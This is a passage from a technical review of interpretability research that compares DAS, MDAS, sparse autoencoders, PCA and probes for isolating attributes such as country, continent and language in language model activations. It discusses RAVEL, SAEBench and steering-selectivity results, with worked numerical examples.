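The mixture of training examples can unintentionally set the relative weight of effect and isolation. HyperDAS uses one cross-entropy loss for all its examples, so the balance depends on how many there are of each kind. It had 34,899 Cause examples and 49,500 isolation examples for cities, but 70,003 Cause examples and 14,396 isolation examples for verbs. Isolation therefore had much less influence on training, relative to the target effect, for verbs than for cities.

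Averaging the isolation terms, as MDAS does, weakens the protection of each attribute as more are added. A language term of 4.6 adds 0.92 to the total loss with five protected attributes, but 0.23 with 20. A feature that disturbs the language might then still lower the total loss, if it reduces the Cause term by more than 0.23. Penalising the largest isolation term instead of the average would avoid this, though it could make training less stable.

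The isolation labels also assume that the model doesn't compute one attribute from another. If the model computes the time zone's name from the continent, intervening on a perfect continent feature would change "Europe/Paris", and the loss would penalize this change. Training would then push the feature away from the variable the model uses.

Training can still isolate a feature from attributes that are not included in the loss. If the model works out a city's currency from its country, a continent feature trained to preserve the country will probably preserve the currency too. But if the model stores the population along a separate direction, no term in the loss penalizes including that direction in the feature.

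## How sparse autoencoders, principal components and probes do on the same test

DAS and MDAS learn their features from the results of swaps. Many researchers instead look for features in activations recorded once, which takes less compute. Huang and colleagues tested three such methods on RAVEL: principal component analysis, a sparse autoencoder and an adversarial probe. All three produce coordinates that can be swapped, but none uses the result of a swap in its training loss.

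### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The full set of components defines a rotation of the original axes.

PCA doesn't label its components, so Huang and colleagues chose the ones for continent by training a linear classifier to predict the continent from all of them, with a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. They then swapped the components whose weights stayed above a threshold.

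Principal components are uncorrelated across the data, but each can still encode several attributes because PCA uses only variance. Suppose a model stores attributes A and B along separate axes with equal variance, and the two tend to occur together. The first component is then their sum and the second their difference, so each carries both attributes. This is the s = A + B and d = A − B arrangement from earlier, but here PCA creates it from axes that each encoded a single attribute.

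### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE expands the activation vector h into a longer list of features f and then rebuilds the vector from them:

f = ReLU(W₁(h − b₂) + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖, plus a penalty on the size of f that keeps most features at zero. Huang and colleagues used an SAE with 16,384 features for 4,096 coordinates, and chose the features for each attribute with the same kind of classifier they used for PCA.

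An SAE describes each city with a few active features out of thousands, but its training loss rewards short descriptions rather than a separate feature for each attribute. When one attribute implies another, the sparsity penalty can itself cause entanglement. *SAEBench* describes this problem, called *feature absorption*, and includes India and Asia among its examples. Separate features for India and Asia would both be active for Mumbai, although being in India already implies being in Asia. The SAE can save one active feature by letting the India feature also supply the Asia direction, while the Asia feature stays at zero for Indian cities. Swapping the India feature then changes the continent as well as the country.

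### The adversarial probe

An ordinary probe finds one way to predict an attribute. An adversarial probe looks for everything a linear classifier could use. Let W have k orthonormal rows, and let θ be the weights of a linear classifier. Training solves

min over θ, max over W: average of the cross-entropy of θᵀ(I − WᵀW)h against A(E)

The classifier θ is trained to predict A from what is left of the vector after W erases k directions, while W is trained to make that prediction as hard as possible. Huang and colleagues used the erased subspace as the feature for A. This seems promising because the subspace should contain the information needed to predict A and little else.

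Correlated attributes are a problem because each predicts the other. Suppose a model reads A from the sign of a coordinate a and B from the sign of a coordinate b. Both coordinates are 1 or −1, each equally often, and they agree for 75% of the training entities. Then b averages 0.5 when a is 1 and −0.5 when a is −1, so the two groups have the averages (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Erasing a alone doesn't hide A, because b still predicts it. Erasing the direction between the averages, (2, 1), makes the averages equal, and a linear classifier can then get no lower cross-entropy than by guessing.

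Swapping that direction from the source (−1, −1) into the base (1, 1) gives (−1.4, −0.2), so the answers about A and B both change. The model never used b to answer questions about A. The probe included b because of a correlation among the training entities.

### The 2024 scores

These are the results on unseen entities for Llama2-7B, in percent, averaged over the five entity types.

| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
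|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 |
| Adversarial probe | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 |

An empty feature would score about 47.7, since the model answered roughly 95.4% of these questions correctly without any intervention. The SAE and the probe score about a point above that baseline. PCA scores eight points below the baseline and a point below swapping the whole vector, which scores 40.5.

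PCA's result is close to that of the whole-vector swap because the PCA swap also replaced much of the city's representation at once. For most attributes, Huang and colleagues got the best score by swapping the largest set of components they tried, and the classifier mostly chose the leading components whatever the size of the set. Those components hold much of what distinguishes one city from another.

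The averages for the other two methods hide more variety. Here are their scores on unseen cities.

| Attribute | SAE Cause | SAE Iso | Probe Cause | Probe Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 15.2 | 82.5 | 21.0 | 89.4 |
| Country | 70.0 | 40.4 | 55.8 | 38.2 |
| Language | 5.0 | 91.8 | 48.0 | 44.6 |
| Latitude | 17.4 | 92.1 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Longitude | 21.2 | 93.3 | 54.0 | 38.2 |
| Time zone | 13.6 | 91.1 | 50.0 | 41.1 |

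The SAE's language feature is nearly empty, while its country feature changes most of the other answers too. Its longitude feature has the same Iso score as the MDAS longitude feature (93.1), but a little under half the Cause score (46.0 for MDAS). So this SAE separated some of the longitude information from the rest, but not enough to change most answers.

The continent was much easier to predict with a probe than to change by intervention. An ordinary probe at layer 7 predicted it with 96% accuracy, but swapping the subspace that the adversarial probe found at layer 16 changed it only 21% of the time. The later layers may compute the continent partly from information that the swap left in place, such as the country.

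I wouldn't read 48.6 as a verdict on SAEs in general, though.

Huang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 100,000 sentences per entity type, while the SAEs in *SAEBench* were trained on 500 million tokens. The classifier may also have picked the wrong features, since it selects features that predict an attribute rather than features that change the model's answer.

### Forty cities in GPT-2 small

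Feature selection is easier to judge if the selection method is also trained on swaps. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, did this with two attributes, country and continent. Because GPT-2 small is a weak model, they put five worked examples in each prompt and kept only cities whose country and continent it identified correctly. They also required each city's name to be a single token, which left 40 cities. Pairing each city with every city, including itself, gave 1,600 swaps for each target attribute. They used 70% of these for training and 20% for testing, so the test set contained new pairings of the same cities.

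They compared four public SAEs:

- one from OpenAI, which keeps only the k most active features
- one by Joseph Bloom, with the standard design
- two from Apollo Research, trained "end to end", so that the model's output stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the original vector (one of them also had to preserve the activations in later layers)

For each SAE, they trained a DBM mask to choose which features to swap. The training labels covered both effect and isolation. For example, when the target was the country, a swap should change the country and preserve the continent. As a baseline, they trained a mask in the same way on the model's own coordinates ("neurons"). For DAS, they learned a rotation and a mask together, again with both kinds of label, so their DAS is closer to MDAS than to the cause-only method. It serves as a ceiling for what a linear feature could achieve.

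These are the results at layer 1, in percent.

| Features | Country Cause | Country Iso | Continent Cause | Continent Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |
| Apollo SAE, end to end | 84 | 24 | 24 | 81 |
| Apollo SAE, also later layers | 86 | 33 | 32 | 82 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |

Neurons had Disentangle scores of 71 and 72 on the two targets, the OpenAI SAE scored 73 on both, and DAS scored 94 and 96. The other three SAEs scored between 43 and 59. At layer 5 the OpenAI SAE fell to 70 on both targets, slightly below the neurons. Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only this SAE could match the neuron baseline and that no SAE came close to DAS.

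The neuron baseline may barely separate the two attributes. With neurons or the OpenAI SAE, the answer about the continent was right about half the time, whichever attribute was the target. We would expect this if the masks had separated nothing and a little under half of the test pairs shared a continent. Suppose the share is 47%. A method could then average 73.5% on either target by swapping the whole vector when the target is the country and swapping nothing when it is the continent. In both cases it would get every country right and 47% of the continents.

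The sizes of the masks fit this explanation. The neuron mask swapped 89% of the coordinates for country and 12% for continent. So the OpenAI SAE's score of 73, which matches the neurons, is probably about what a trivial intervention would get. A trivial intervention can't explain the DAS result, because none could get both answers right more than 90% of the time.

Some of the DAS score in GPT-2 small could depend on these 40 cities, because DAS was tested on the same cities it was trained on. It reached about 95% in each of the first seven layers, where the model has done little processing. In Llama2-7B, MDAS features from early layers failed on new cities.

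### The cost of an imperfect reconstruction

Chaudhary and Geiger also measured the damage from an SAE's reconstruction alone, by substituting it for the original vector without swapping any features. At layer 1, GPT-2 small still gave the right country for 95% of prompts with the OpenAI SAE, 56% with Bloom's, 67% with Apollo's end-to-end SAE and almost none with the other Apollo SAE. These errors lower the score even before features are selected, because a feature can't preserve the continent if the model has already lost it.

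That last figure is hard to reconcile with the table above, where swaps through the same SAE produced the expected country 86% of the time. The paper doesn't explain the difference. At layer 5 the damage varied less across the four SAEs, which preserved between 61% and 90% of answers.

Researchers can avoid the damage by adding the reconstruction error back after the swap. *SAEBench* tried this on RAVEL, but the change often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02 and reduced the Cause score as well. One likely reason is that the error comes from the base, so it can carry information about Paris that the swap was supposed to replace. *SAEBench* leaves the error out.

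### Newer SAEs and better selection

*SAEBench* trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, the most important of them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its version of RAVEL uses six attributes: country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel laureates. It replaces Huang and colleagues' classifier with a multi-task mask, trained on 3,500 examples in which the target attribute should change and 3,500 in which other attributes should stay the same.

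The original ReLU design did worse on this test than all the newer ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn features at several levels of detail, did best in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features. They also showed less absorption, which fits the idea that absorption mixes up nested attributes such as country and continent. Scores generally improved with more active features, even above 400, where researchers usually find the features harder to interpret. *SAEBench* suggests that too much sparsity forces several concepts into one feature.

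For comparison, *SAEBench* combined MDAS with a multi-task mask and reached 0.87. Two papers from 2026 give scores for SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 65,000 features | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.706 |
| An SAE trained on whitened activations | 0.698 | 0.736 | 0.717 |

The Gemma Scope result comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), but its Iso score is calculated here from the other two scores. The other row is one of the configurations in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which rescales activations to vary equally in every direction.

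The difference between these scores and the 48.6 from 2024 does not show that SAEs have improved, because the model, the attributes and the way of choosing features have all changed. Continent, field and gender also have few values, so the trivial baseline may be well above 50% if many test pairs share a value. The fairer comparison is with the 0.87, which came from the same test. The gap of about 0.15 suggests that a learned rotation still separates these attributes better than any selection of SAE features, although the rotation had ten passes through the training data and the SAE masks had only two.

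Chanin ran the evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE. The standard deviation was 0.001 for the Disentangle score but 0.019 for Cause. Iso must therefore have fallen by almost exactly as much as Cause rose from run to run. If two SAEs are each evaluated once, their Cause scores would need to differ by about 0.075 for the difference to be reliable.

Chanin also checked other SAE benchmarks against artificial data with known features, but couldn't check RAVEL this way because it needs a real language model to intervene on. A stable Disentangle score shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it could still rank SAEs incorrectly.

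The way an SAE is trained also affects its score. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that end-to-end SAEs had notably lower RAVEL scores than ordinary ones, even when they preserved the model's predictions about equally well. Preserving predictions evidently doesn't ensure that the features are separate. Finishing with a short period of end-to-end training raised the scores of ReLU SAEs but lowered those of TopK SAEs.

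### The comparison in MIB

Mueller and colleagues tested SAEs on a wider range of variables, including the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question and the carry in addition. They used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained the same kind of mask to select SAE features, principal components or plain coordinates. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than plain coordinates.

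This weakens the argument that poor selection explains the SAEs' results, since every set of features had the same selection method. But the argument could still be right, because a mask over tens of thousands of SAE features has many more entries to learn than a mask over a few thousand coordinates, and may need more training examples to learn them well. The finding also covers the benchmark as a whole, so SAEs could still do better on particular attributes.

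Later progress on this part of the benchmark came from other kinds of featurizer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition in which only one team entered the track for locating variables. The team's two methods used low-dimensional and non-linear projections and brought significant gains. If they hold up, the restriction to rotations may have limited DAS as well.

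### What an SAE offers without a list of attributes

Unlike MDAS, an SAE needs no labels to train, and the same features are then available for any attribute. RAVEL scores don't reflect this advantage because the benchmark tests a fixed list of attributes.

The advantage shrinks once someone has to choose features. The mask in *SAEBench* is trained on labelled examples of both effect and isolation, so it needs a list of attributes, as MDAS does. Huang and colleagues' classifier needed labels only for the target attribute, but the features it chose were barely better than empty ones on average. So far, the SAE scores that look respectable have relied on the supervision that SAEs were meant to avoid.

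SAEs may be more useful earlier, when choosing which attributes to test. In *SAEBench*, a language model described each feature based on texts that activated it, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate the feature. The predictions were much more accurate for SAE features than for neurons or principal components. Someone studying the continent feature could look through the SAE features active on "Paris", notice one for currency, and add currency questions to the isolation test.

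## Measures from correlation and measures from steering

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, and swapping each one while checking every attribute would take a huge number of runs. Research on disentangled representations has produced scores that take less computation because they need only recorded activations and labels for the concepts in each text, such as its tense or topic. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues found that features that do well on these scores usually did not change one concept at a time when a researcher intervened on them.

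### The mean correlation coefficient

The simplest score is the *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC). For each concept zⱼ, one finds the feature fᵢ whose activation has the strongest correlation with the concept's label, then averages over the n concepts:

MCC = (1/n) · Σⱼ maxᵢ |corr(fᵢ, zⱼ)|

An MCC of 1 means every concept has a feature that tracks it perfectly. Some versions also require each concept to have its own feature.

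A high MCC does not rule out entanglement. Suppose that in the earlier network, which stores s = A + B and d = A − B, A and B are each 0 or 1 equally often. If A and B vary independently, s and d each correlate with both A and B at 0.71 in absolute value, so the MCC is 0.71. If A and B correlate at 0.9, s correlates with both at 0.97, and the MCC is 0.97 if both concepts may use the same feature. The network is the same in both cases, and swapping s changes A and B together.

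Requiring separate features doesn't solve this in general. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the MCC of a linear mixture approaches 1 as the underlying factors become more correlated, even with one feature per factor. They also found that random features carrying no information reached an MCC of 0.83 when there were half as many features as samples. When there are many candidates, one of them will correlate with the label by chance, and this correlation grows roughly as √(2 ln m / n) for m features and n samples. Joshi and colleagues consider the MCC unreliable with fewer than about ten samples per feature. By that standard, the 4,096 coordinates of a Llama2-7B activation vector would require about 41,000 texts.

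### Disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) provides a more detailed set of scores. One first trains a classifier to predict each concept from all the features, and records the relative importance Rᵢⱼ of feature i for concept j. The importances for each concept add up to 1.

*Disentanglement* (D) measures whether a feature is important for one concept or for several. For feature i, divide its importances by their sum to get shares Pᵢⱼ. With K concepts,

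Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · log_K Pᵢⱼ

Suppose a feature's shares over four concepts are 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. Multiplying each share by its base-4 logarithm and adding the results gives −0.31, and adding 1 gives the feature's disentanglement, 0.69. If all four shares are 0.25, the sum is −1 and the disentanglement is 0. A feature that matters for only one concept has a disentanglement of 1. The overall score weights each feature by its total importance, so features that predict nothing hardly count.

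*Completeness* (C) applies the same calculation to each concept across the features, with logarithms to the base of the number of features. It is 1 if only one feature matters for predicting the concept, and 0 if every feature is equally important. Because of this base, the score depends heavily on the total number of features. A concept that depends equally on ten features has a completeness of 0 if there are ten in total, but 0.72 if there are 4,096.

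*Informativeness* (I) measures how well a classifier can predict the concepts from all the features together. *Explicitness* (E) measures how simple that classifier can be. To compute it, one trains classifiers of increasing capacity and plots their loss against capacity. Explicitness is 1 if the simplest classifier has the lowest loss, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from the baseline to the best possible value.

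The network with s and d shows why we need all of these scores. A linear classifier recovers A and B exactly from the two coordinates, so informativeness and explicitness are perfect. But when A and B vary independently, each coordinate is equally important for both, so disentanglement is 0. Eastwood and colleagues make the same point about linear mixtures in general. They also prove that each feature is one of the concepts, apart from its sign and scale, if there are as many features as concepts, a linear classifier makes no errors, and D and C are both 1.

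SAEs don't meet the first of these conditions, because they have thousands of features for a handful of concepts. This can inflate the disentanglement score, D. When Joshi and colleagues mixed five factors linearly into features, D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the features were still mixtures.

### An earlier score based on intervention

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, proposed a measure for networks that turn images into features. Their *interventional robustness score* (IRS) tests a feature that supposedly represents one factor, such as an object's size. One holds the size fixed, changes the other factors, and finds the largest resulting shift in the feature. Then

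IRS = 1 − (average of the largest shifts with the size fixed) / (largest shift when every factor can vary)

Suppose a feature's value is a + 0.2b, where the factors a and b are each 1 or −1 equally often. When a is held fixed, changing b moves the feature at most 0.2 from its mean. When both vary, the feature moves at most 1.2 from its mean. The IRS for a is therefore 1 − 0.2/1.2, or about 0.83.

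The IRS uses the largest shift, so it can reveal problems that an average would obscure. Suter and colleagues found one feature that ranked in the top 18% on a disentanglement score based on importances, but in the bottom 4% on the IRS. The feature was very informative about an object's size, but changing the object's position or orientation could also shift it considerably.

The IRS assumes that one can change each factor without changing the others, which isn't true of a city's country and continent. Like the older definition of disentanglement, it tests how a feature responds to changes in the input, not how the model's answers respond to changes in the feature.

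### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates labelled sentences, so that they would know every relevant concept in the text. Each sentence has a voice (active or passive), a tense (past or present), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. They could set the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain anywhere from zero to perfect by adding more positive sentences about science to the training set.

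They used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-70M. For each model, they trained several types of SAE on activations from a middle layer. They also trained, on the last layer, sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from the differences between the activations of two sentences. For comparison, they tested linear probes, the models' own neurons, an SAE with random weights, and public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

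Their version of the MCC avoids much of the inflation described above. They chose the best feature for each concept on the training sentences, but computed its correlation with the concept on the test sentences, where the concepts were uncorrelated. Probes had much higher MCCs than SAEs until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.9. The MCCs of SSAEs stayed about the same even when that correlation was perfect.

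All the SAE types had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness. The neurons did not, even though they also greatly outnumber the concepts, so a surplus of features probably doesn't fully explain the SAEs' high scores. Completeness was low. Most features predicted only one concept, but each concept involved many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them before adding more made little difference.

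Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a feature would affect only its own concept. They thought that if something went wrong, it would be because one feature out of many had too little effect.

### Steering one feature at a time

For each concept value, such as "positive", they set the most strongly correlated feature to five times its highest activation on the training data. They then decoded the features back into an activation vector and added the SAE's original reconstruction error, so that only the steering could change the model's behaviour.

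To measure the effects, they trained probes on the last layer to predict each concept. Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the log odds of value j after steering the top feature for value i. The two scores are

Selectivity(i) = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σ_{j≠i} |Δᵢⱼ|

Independence(i) = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σ_{j≠i} |Δⱼᵢ|

*Selectivity* compares a feature's effect on its own concept with its effects on other concepts. *Independence* compares the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept with the effects of other concepts' features on it. The sums of these other effects leave out other values of the same concept, since making a text more positive should also make it less negative. They also leave out the target, so both scores can exceed 1.

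The table gives the mean selectivity for each type of SAE, with the highest value for any single feature in brackets.

| SAE type | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
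| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Mean selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84, and mean independence between 0.23 and 0.76. Steering raised the log odds of the target, but it also changed many unrelated concepts. A few features were much more selective than the rest. Stronger correlation in the training data didn't consistently worsen the results.

The four concepts have 11 values in total, so the denominator of selectivity is the sum of seven to nine changes. A feature that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, and even the ReLU SAEs scored higher. With eight other values, a selectivity of 0.25 means that the average side effect was half as large as the effect on the target, and 0.84 means that it was about 15% as large.

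Because the denominator is a sum, selectivity falls as researchers test more concepts, even if the typical side effect stays the same size. Concepts with two values also count double. If steering makes a sentence more passive, it also makes it less active, and both changes enter the sum.

Low selectivity also doesn't imply a low Iso score, which depends on how often the answers about other attributes change. Suppose steering raises the target's log odds from −4 to 4 and moves each of eight others by 4, from 6 to 2 or −6 to −2. The selectivity is 8/32, or 0.25. But none of the eight crosses zero, so a test that only counts changed answers would show no side effects.

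### Why a good predictor can have the wrong effect

One possible explanation is that the researchers steered the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that promote it in the output. The first kind were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. Choosing features by their correlation with the input could easily favour the first kind.

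Mueller and colleagues checked this by selecting features differently. They multiplied each feature's activation by the gradient of a last-layer probe with respect to that feature. The gradient estimates how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the probe. The features with the highest values had much larger effects on their targets but slightly lower selectivity. So poor selection may explain weak steering, but it doesn't seem to explain the side effects. Selecting for a large effect doesn't exclude other concepts, and neither does training DAS on the target effect alone.

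A more basic problem with correlation is that it can't always determine an intervention's effect. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give a simple example in which an activation vector has two coordinates that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. They prove more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they never vary on the observed texts, no score computed from those activations and outputs can determine its effect. Two models could have the same activations and outputs on all of those texts and still respond differently to the intervention.

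The model's gradients supply the missing information. Guo and colleagues tested them on SAEs for four language models by setting single features to zero and recording how the log probability of the correct answer changed. When zeroing a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted its direction in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe's figures are low partly because it read only the last token, while many of the features were active only at earlier ones, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

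In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first on a correlational score barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Guo and colleagues studied a feature's effect on a single answer, not its side effects. Repeating the gradient calculation for each of the other attributes could estimate those side effects with little compute, before running any interventions. The estimate would be reliable only for moderate changes. When Guo and colleagues steered features by five times their highest activation, the actual effect usually differed from the gradient's estimate by more than half of that estimate.

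### Effects that add up can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features interfere with each other. They call two features *disjoint* if steering both has the same effect as adding up the effects of steering each one:

Δ(i and k together on j) = Δᵢⱼ + Δₖⱼ

They tried steering strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation and compared the predicted sums with the actual changes for science and for positive sentiment. The R², the share of the variation in the actual changes that the predictions account for, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every type of SAE in both models, so the features hardly interacted.

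The effects of steering two features can add up perfectly even when there are large side effects. Suppose steering the science feature raises the log odds of "science" by 4, steering the sentiment feature raises them by 1, and steering both raises them by 5. The effects are additive, but the increase of 1 is a side effect, because steering the sentiment feature shouldn't change the domain.

A linear readout shows why the two properties are so different. Let the log odds of concept j be wⱼ·h, where h is the activation vector, and let steering two features add the vectors a and b. The change is then

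wⱼ·(h + a + b) − wⱼ·h = wⱼ·a + wⱼ·b

The effects add up for any a and b, even random ones. The first feature is selective only if wⱼ·a is zero for every concept except its target. An R² close to 1 therefore shows that the response is nearly linear, which helps predict the effects of combining features, but it is very weak evidence about whether each feature affects only one concept.

### Where the probe and the steering strength matter

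Some of this additivity, and some of the side effects, may come from how Mueller and colleagues measured effects. They steered SSAE features at the last layer, where they also applied the probes. With no layers in between, the effects on a linear probe's output add almost automatically. They steered the other SAEs' features at a middle layer, and the added vector can travel along the residual stream to the last layer. If it overlaps with the probe's direction for voice, the probe will register a change in voice even if the model would not write differently.

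Mueller and colleagues checked that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. That makes the probes trustworthy on ordinary sentences, but steering to five times the highest activation takes the model well outside their range. They also give examples of generated text, including a continuation of "Once upon a time" that became a story about a girl with congenital heart disease after they steered a science feature in Gemma-2-2B. They didn't measure how often the other concepts changed in such texts.

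Strong steering can also disturb other concepts because transformers rescale the activation vector before each component uses it. A large addition in one direction therefore shrinks the vector's values in the other directions. Suppose the first coordinate of the vector (3, 4, 0) encodes voice. The vector's length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1 the voice coordinate is 0.60. If steering adds 12 to the third coordinate, the length becomes 13 and the rescaled voice coordinate falls to 0.23, even though the added vector is at right angles to voice.

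The additivity result counts against this as the main explanation. If steering a second feature added another 12 at right angles to all the rest, adding the two separate effects would give a predicted fall of 0.74 in the voice coordinate, but the actual fall would be 0.43. Mueller and colleagues found no such shortfall for the two concept values they tested. All the selectivity scores above come from the strongest setting, so it would still be useful to know how selective the features are at ordinary activation levels.

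The experiment also steers only one feature per concept, although the low completeness scores suggest that the models' concepts involve many SAE features. A group of features might be more selective than its top feature alone, because the features' side effects could cancel out. *SAEBench* uses masks to select such groups, though for a different set of attributes.

Finally, the sentences come from a simple grammar and vary in only four concepts. Real text varies in far more ways, and its concepts are harder to define. I expect selective steering to be harder on real text, because the grammar gave the SAEs unusually clean data. The selectivity figures are specific to these four concepts and can't serve as estimates for SAE features in general.

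### What each measure detects and misses

Cause and Iso come from interchanges, which set a feature to a value from a real input, while the steering scores come from pushing a feature far above its usual range.

| Measure | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MCC | Whether each concept has a feature that tracks it | Other concepts in the same feature, and all effects on the model's answers |
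| Disentanglement | Features that help to predict several concepts | Side effects of changing a feature that predicts only one |
| Completeness | Concepts that involve many features | Whether changing any of those features changes the concept |
| Informativeness and explicitness | Whether a classifier can recover the concepts, and how simple it can be | How the concepts are divided among the features |
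| IRS | Features that respond to the wrong factor, even rarely | What later layers use the feature for |
| Steering selectivity | Side effects on other concepts, including those too small to change an answer | Concepts without a probe, and target effects that are weak in absolute terms |
| Steering independence | Concepts that the features for other concepts also change | A feature's own side effects on other concepts |
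| Disjointness | Interactions between two features | Side effects that simply add up |
| Cause | Whether a swap produces the source's value for the target | Everything else that the feature carries |
| Iso | Changed answers about the other listed attributes | Unlisted attributes, shifts too small to change an answer, and features that do nothing |

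## Attributes that no tested method separates

When a researcher trains a feature only for its target effect, a low Iso score may just mean that the feature includes unnecessary directions. This explanation is less likely with MDAS, because its loss penalises changes to every other listed attribute. Huang and colleagues still found pairs of attributes in Llama2-7B that MDAS could not fully separate.

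### The pairs in Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues compared five supervised methods: the adversarial probe, DBM, DAS, and the multi-task versions MDBM and MDAS. With all five, country and language were hard to separate, and so were latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. The methods have different losses and find different features, so a quirk of one loss is unlikely to explain the pattern.

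MDAS's scores on unseen cities suggest that it partly isolates these attributes, although the paper says it "cannot isolate" them. Iso averages the share of answers that stay correct across five attributes. No share can exceed 1, so each must be at least 1 − 5·(1 − Iso). Swapping the latitude feature gave an Iso of 91.4%, so at least 57% of the longitude answers stayed correct. When the longitude feature was swapped, at least 65% of the latitude answers stayed correct. However, each feature changed its own attribute less than half the time.

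Country and language had the two lowest Iso scores, 82.7% and 86.4%, so the same calculation rules out little for them. Swapping the country feature could have changed up to 86% of the language answers. The source's language probably appeared much less often than that, because all the off-diagonal values in the MDAS matrix were small.

Other models may represent country and language more separately. Mueller and colleagues generally found evidence that methods could separate continent, country and language in the two models they tested.

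A low Iso score after isolation training shows that at least one of several assumptions is false. The model may not represent the two attributes separately, or may not do so at the chosen layer and token. It may represent them in a way that no rotation can isolate, or the training pairs may vary too little for training to find the right directions. The model may also compute one attribute from the other, in which case the labels are based on a false assumption.

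### Correlated attributes and similar answers

Correlation between attributes does not fully explain which ones stay entangled. If two attributes nearly always change together in the training pairs, a method has little evidence about which directions encode each attribute, so the most correlated attributes should be the hardest to separate. But latitude and longitude stayed entangled, although they are less correlated than country is with continent or time zone. Language and continent could be separated, even though most people in South American cities speak Spanish or Portuguese.

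Correlation could still explain why no tested method separates a city's country from its language. When cities in different countries share a language, it is usually one of a few widespread languages, such as English or Spanish, so methods have few examples that distinguish the two attributes for other languages.

Latitude and longitude have the same answer format, since both are numbers. One of RAVEL's prompts gives Rio de Janeiro's latitude as 23, without the minus sign. A latitude feature might therefore carry a number that the model outputs for either question. Tokyo is at about 36° north and 140° east. If its latitude feature carries only "36", swapping it into a prompt about Paris and asking for the longitude should give 36. If the feature carries both coordinates, the answer should be 140. Both answers lower Iso, but only 140, Tokyo's longitude, counts in Huang and colleagues' matrix.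 They saw the entanglement in that matrix, so copying the wrong number can't be the main cause.

A shared format better explains the entanglement of continent and time zone. To answer "Asia/Kolkata", the model has to write the name of a continent first. Some of RAVEL's prompts call for an offset instead, such as "UTC+5:30". If the wording causes the entanglement, swapping the continent feature should change the named time zones much more often than the offsets. Swaps between Chicago and São Paulo would also test this, because the continent changes from North to South America while both time zones begin with "America".

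### Should "Japan" go with "Europe"?

If an intervention replaces Paris's country with Tokyo's, then by RAVEL's labels the model should answer "Japan" to the country question and still answer "Europe" to the continent question. *SAEBench* describes the same requirement for language, where the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, require the opposite. Knowledge editing changes a fact that a model has learned, usually by altering its weights. Cohen and colleagues call the other facts that have to change as a result *ripple effects*. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the language spoken in Rome and the country of the Colosseum should change too.

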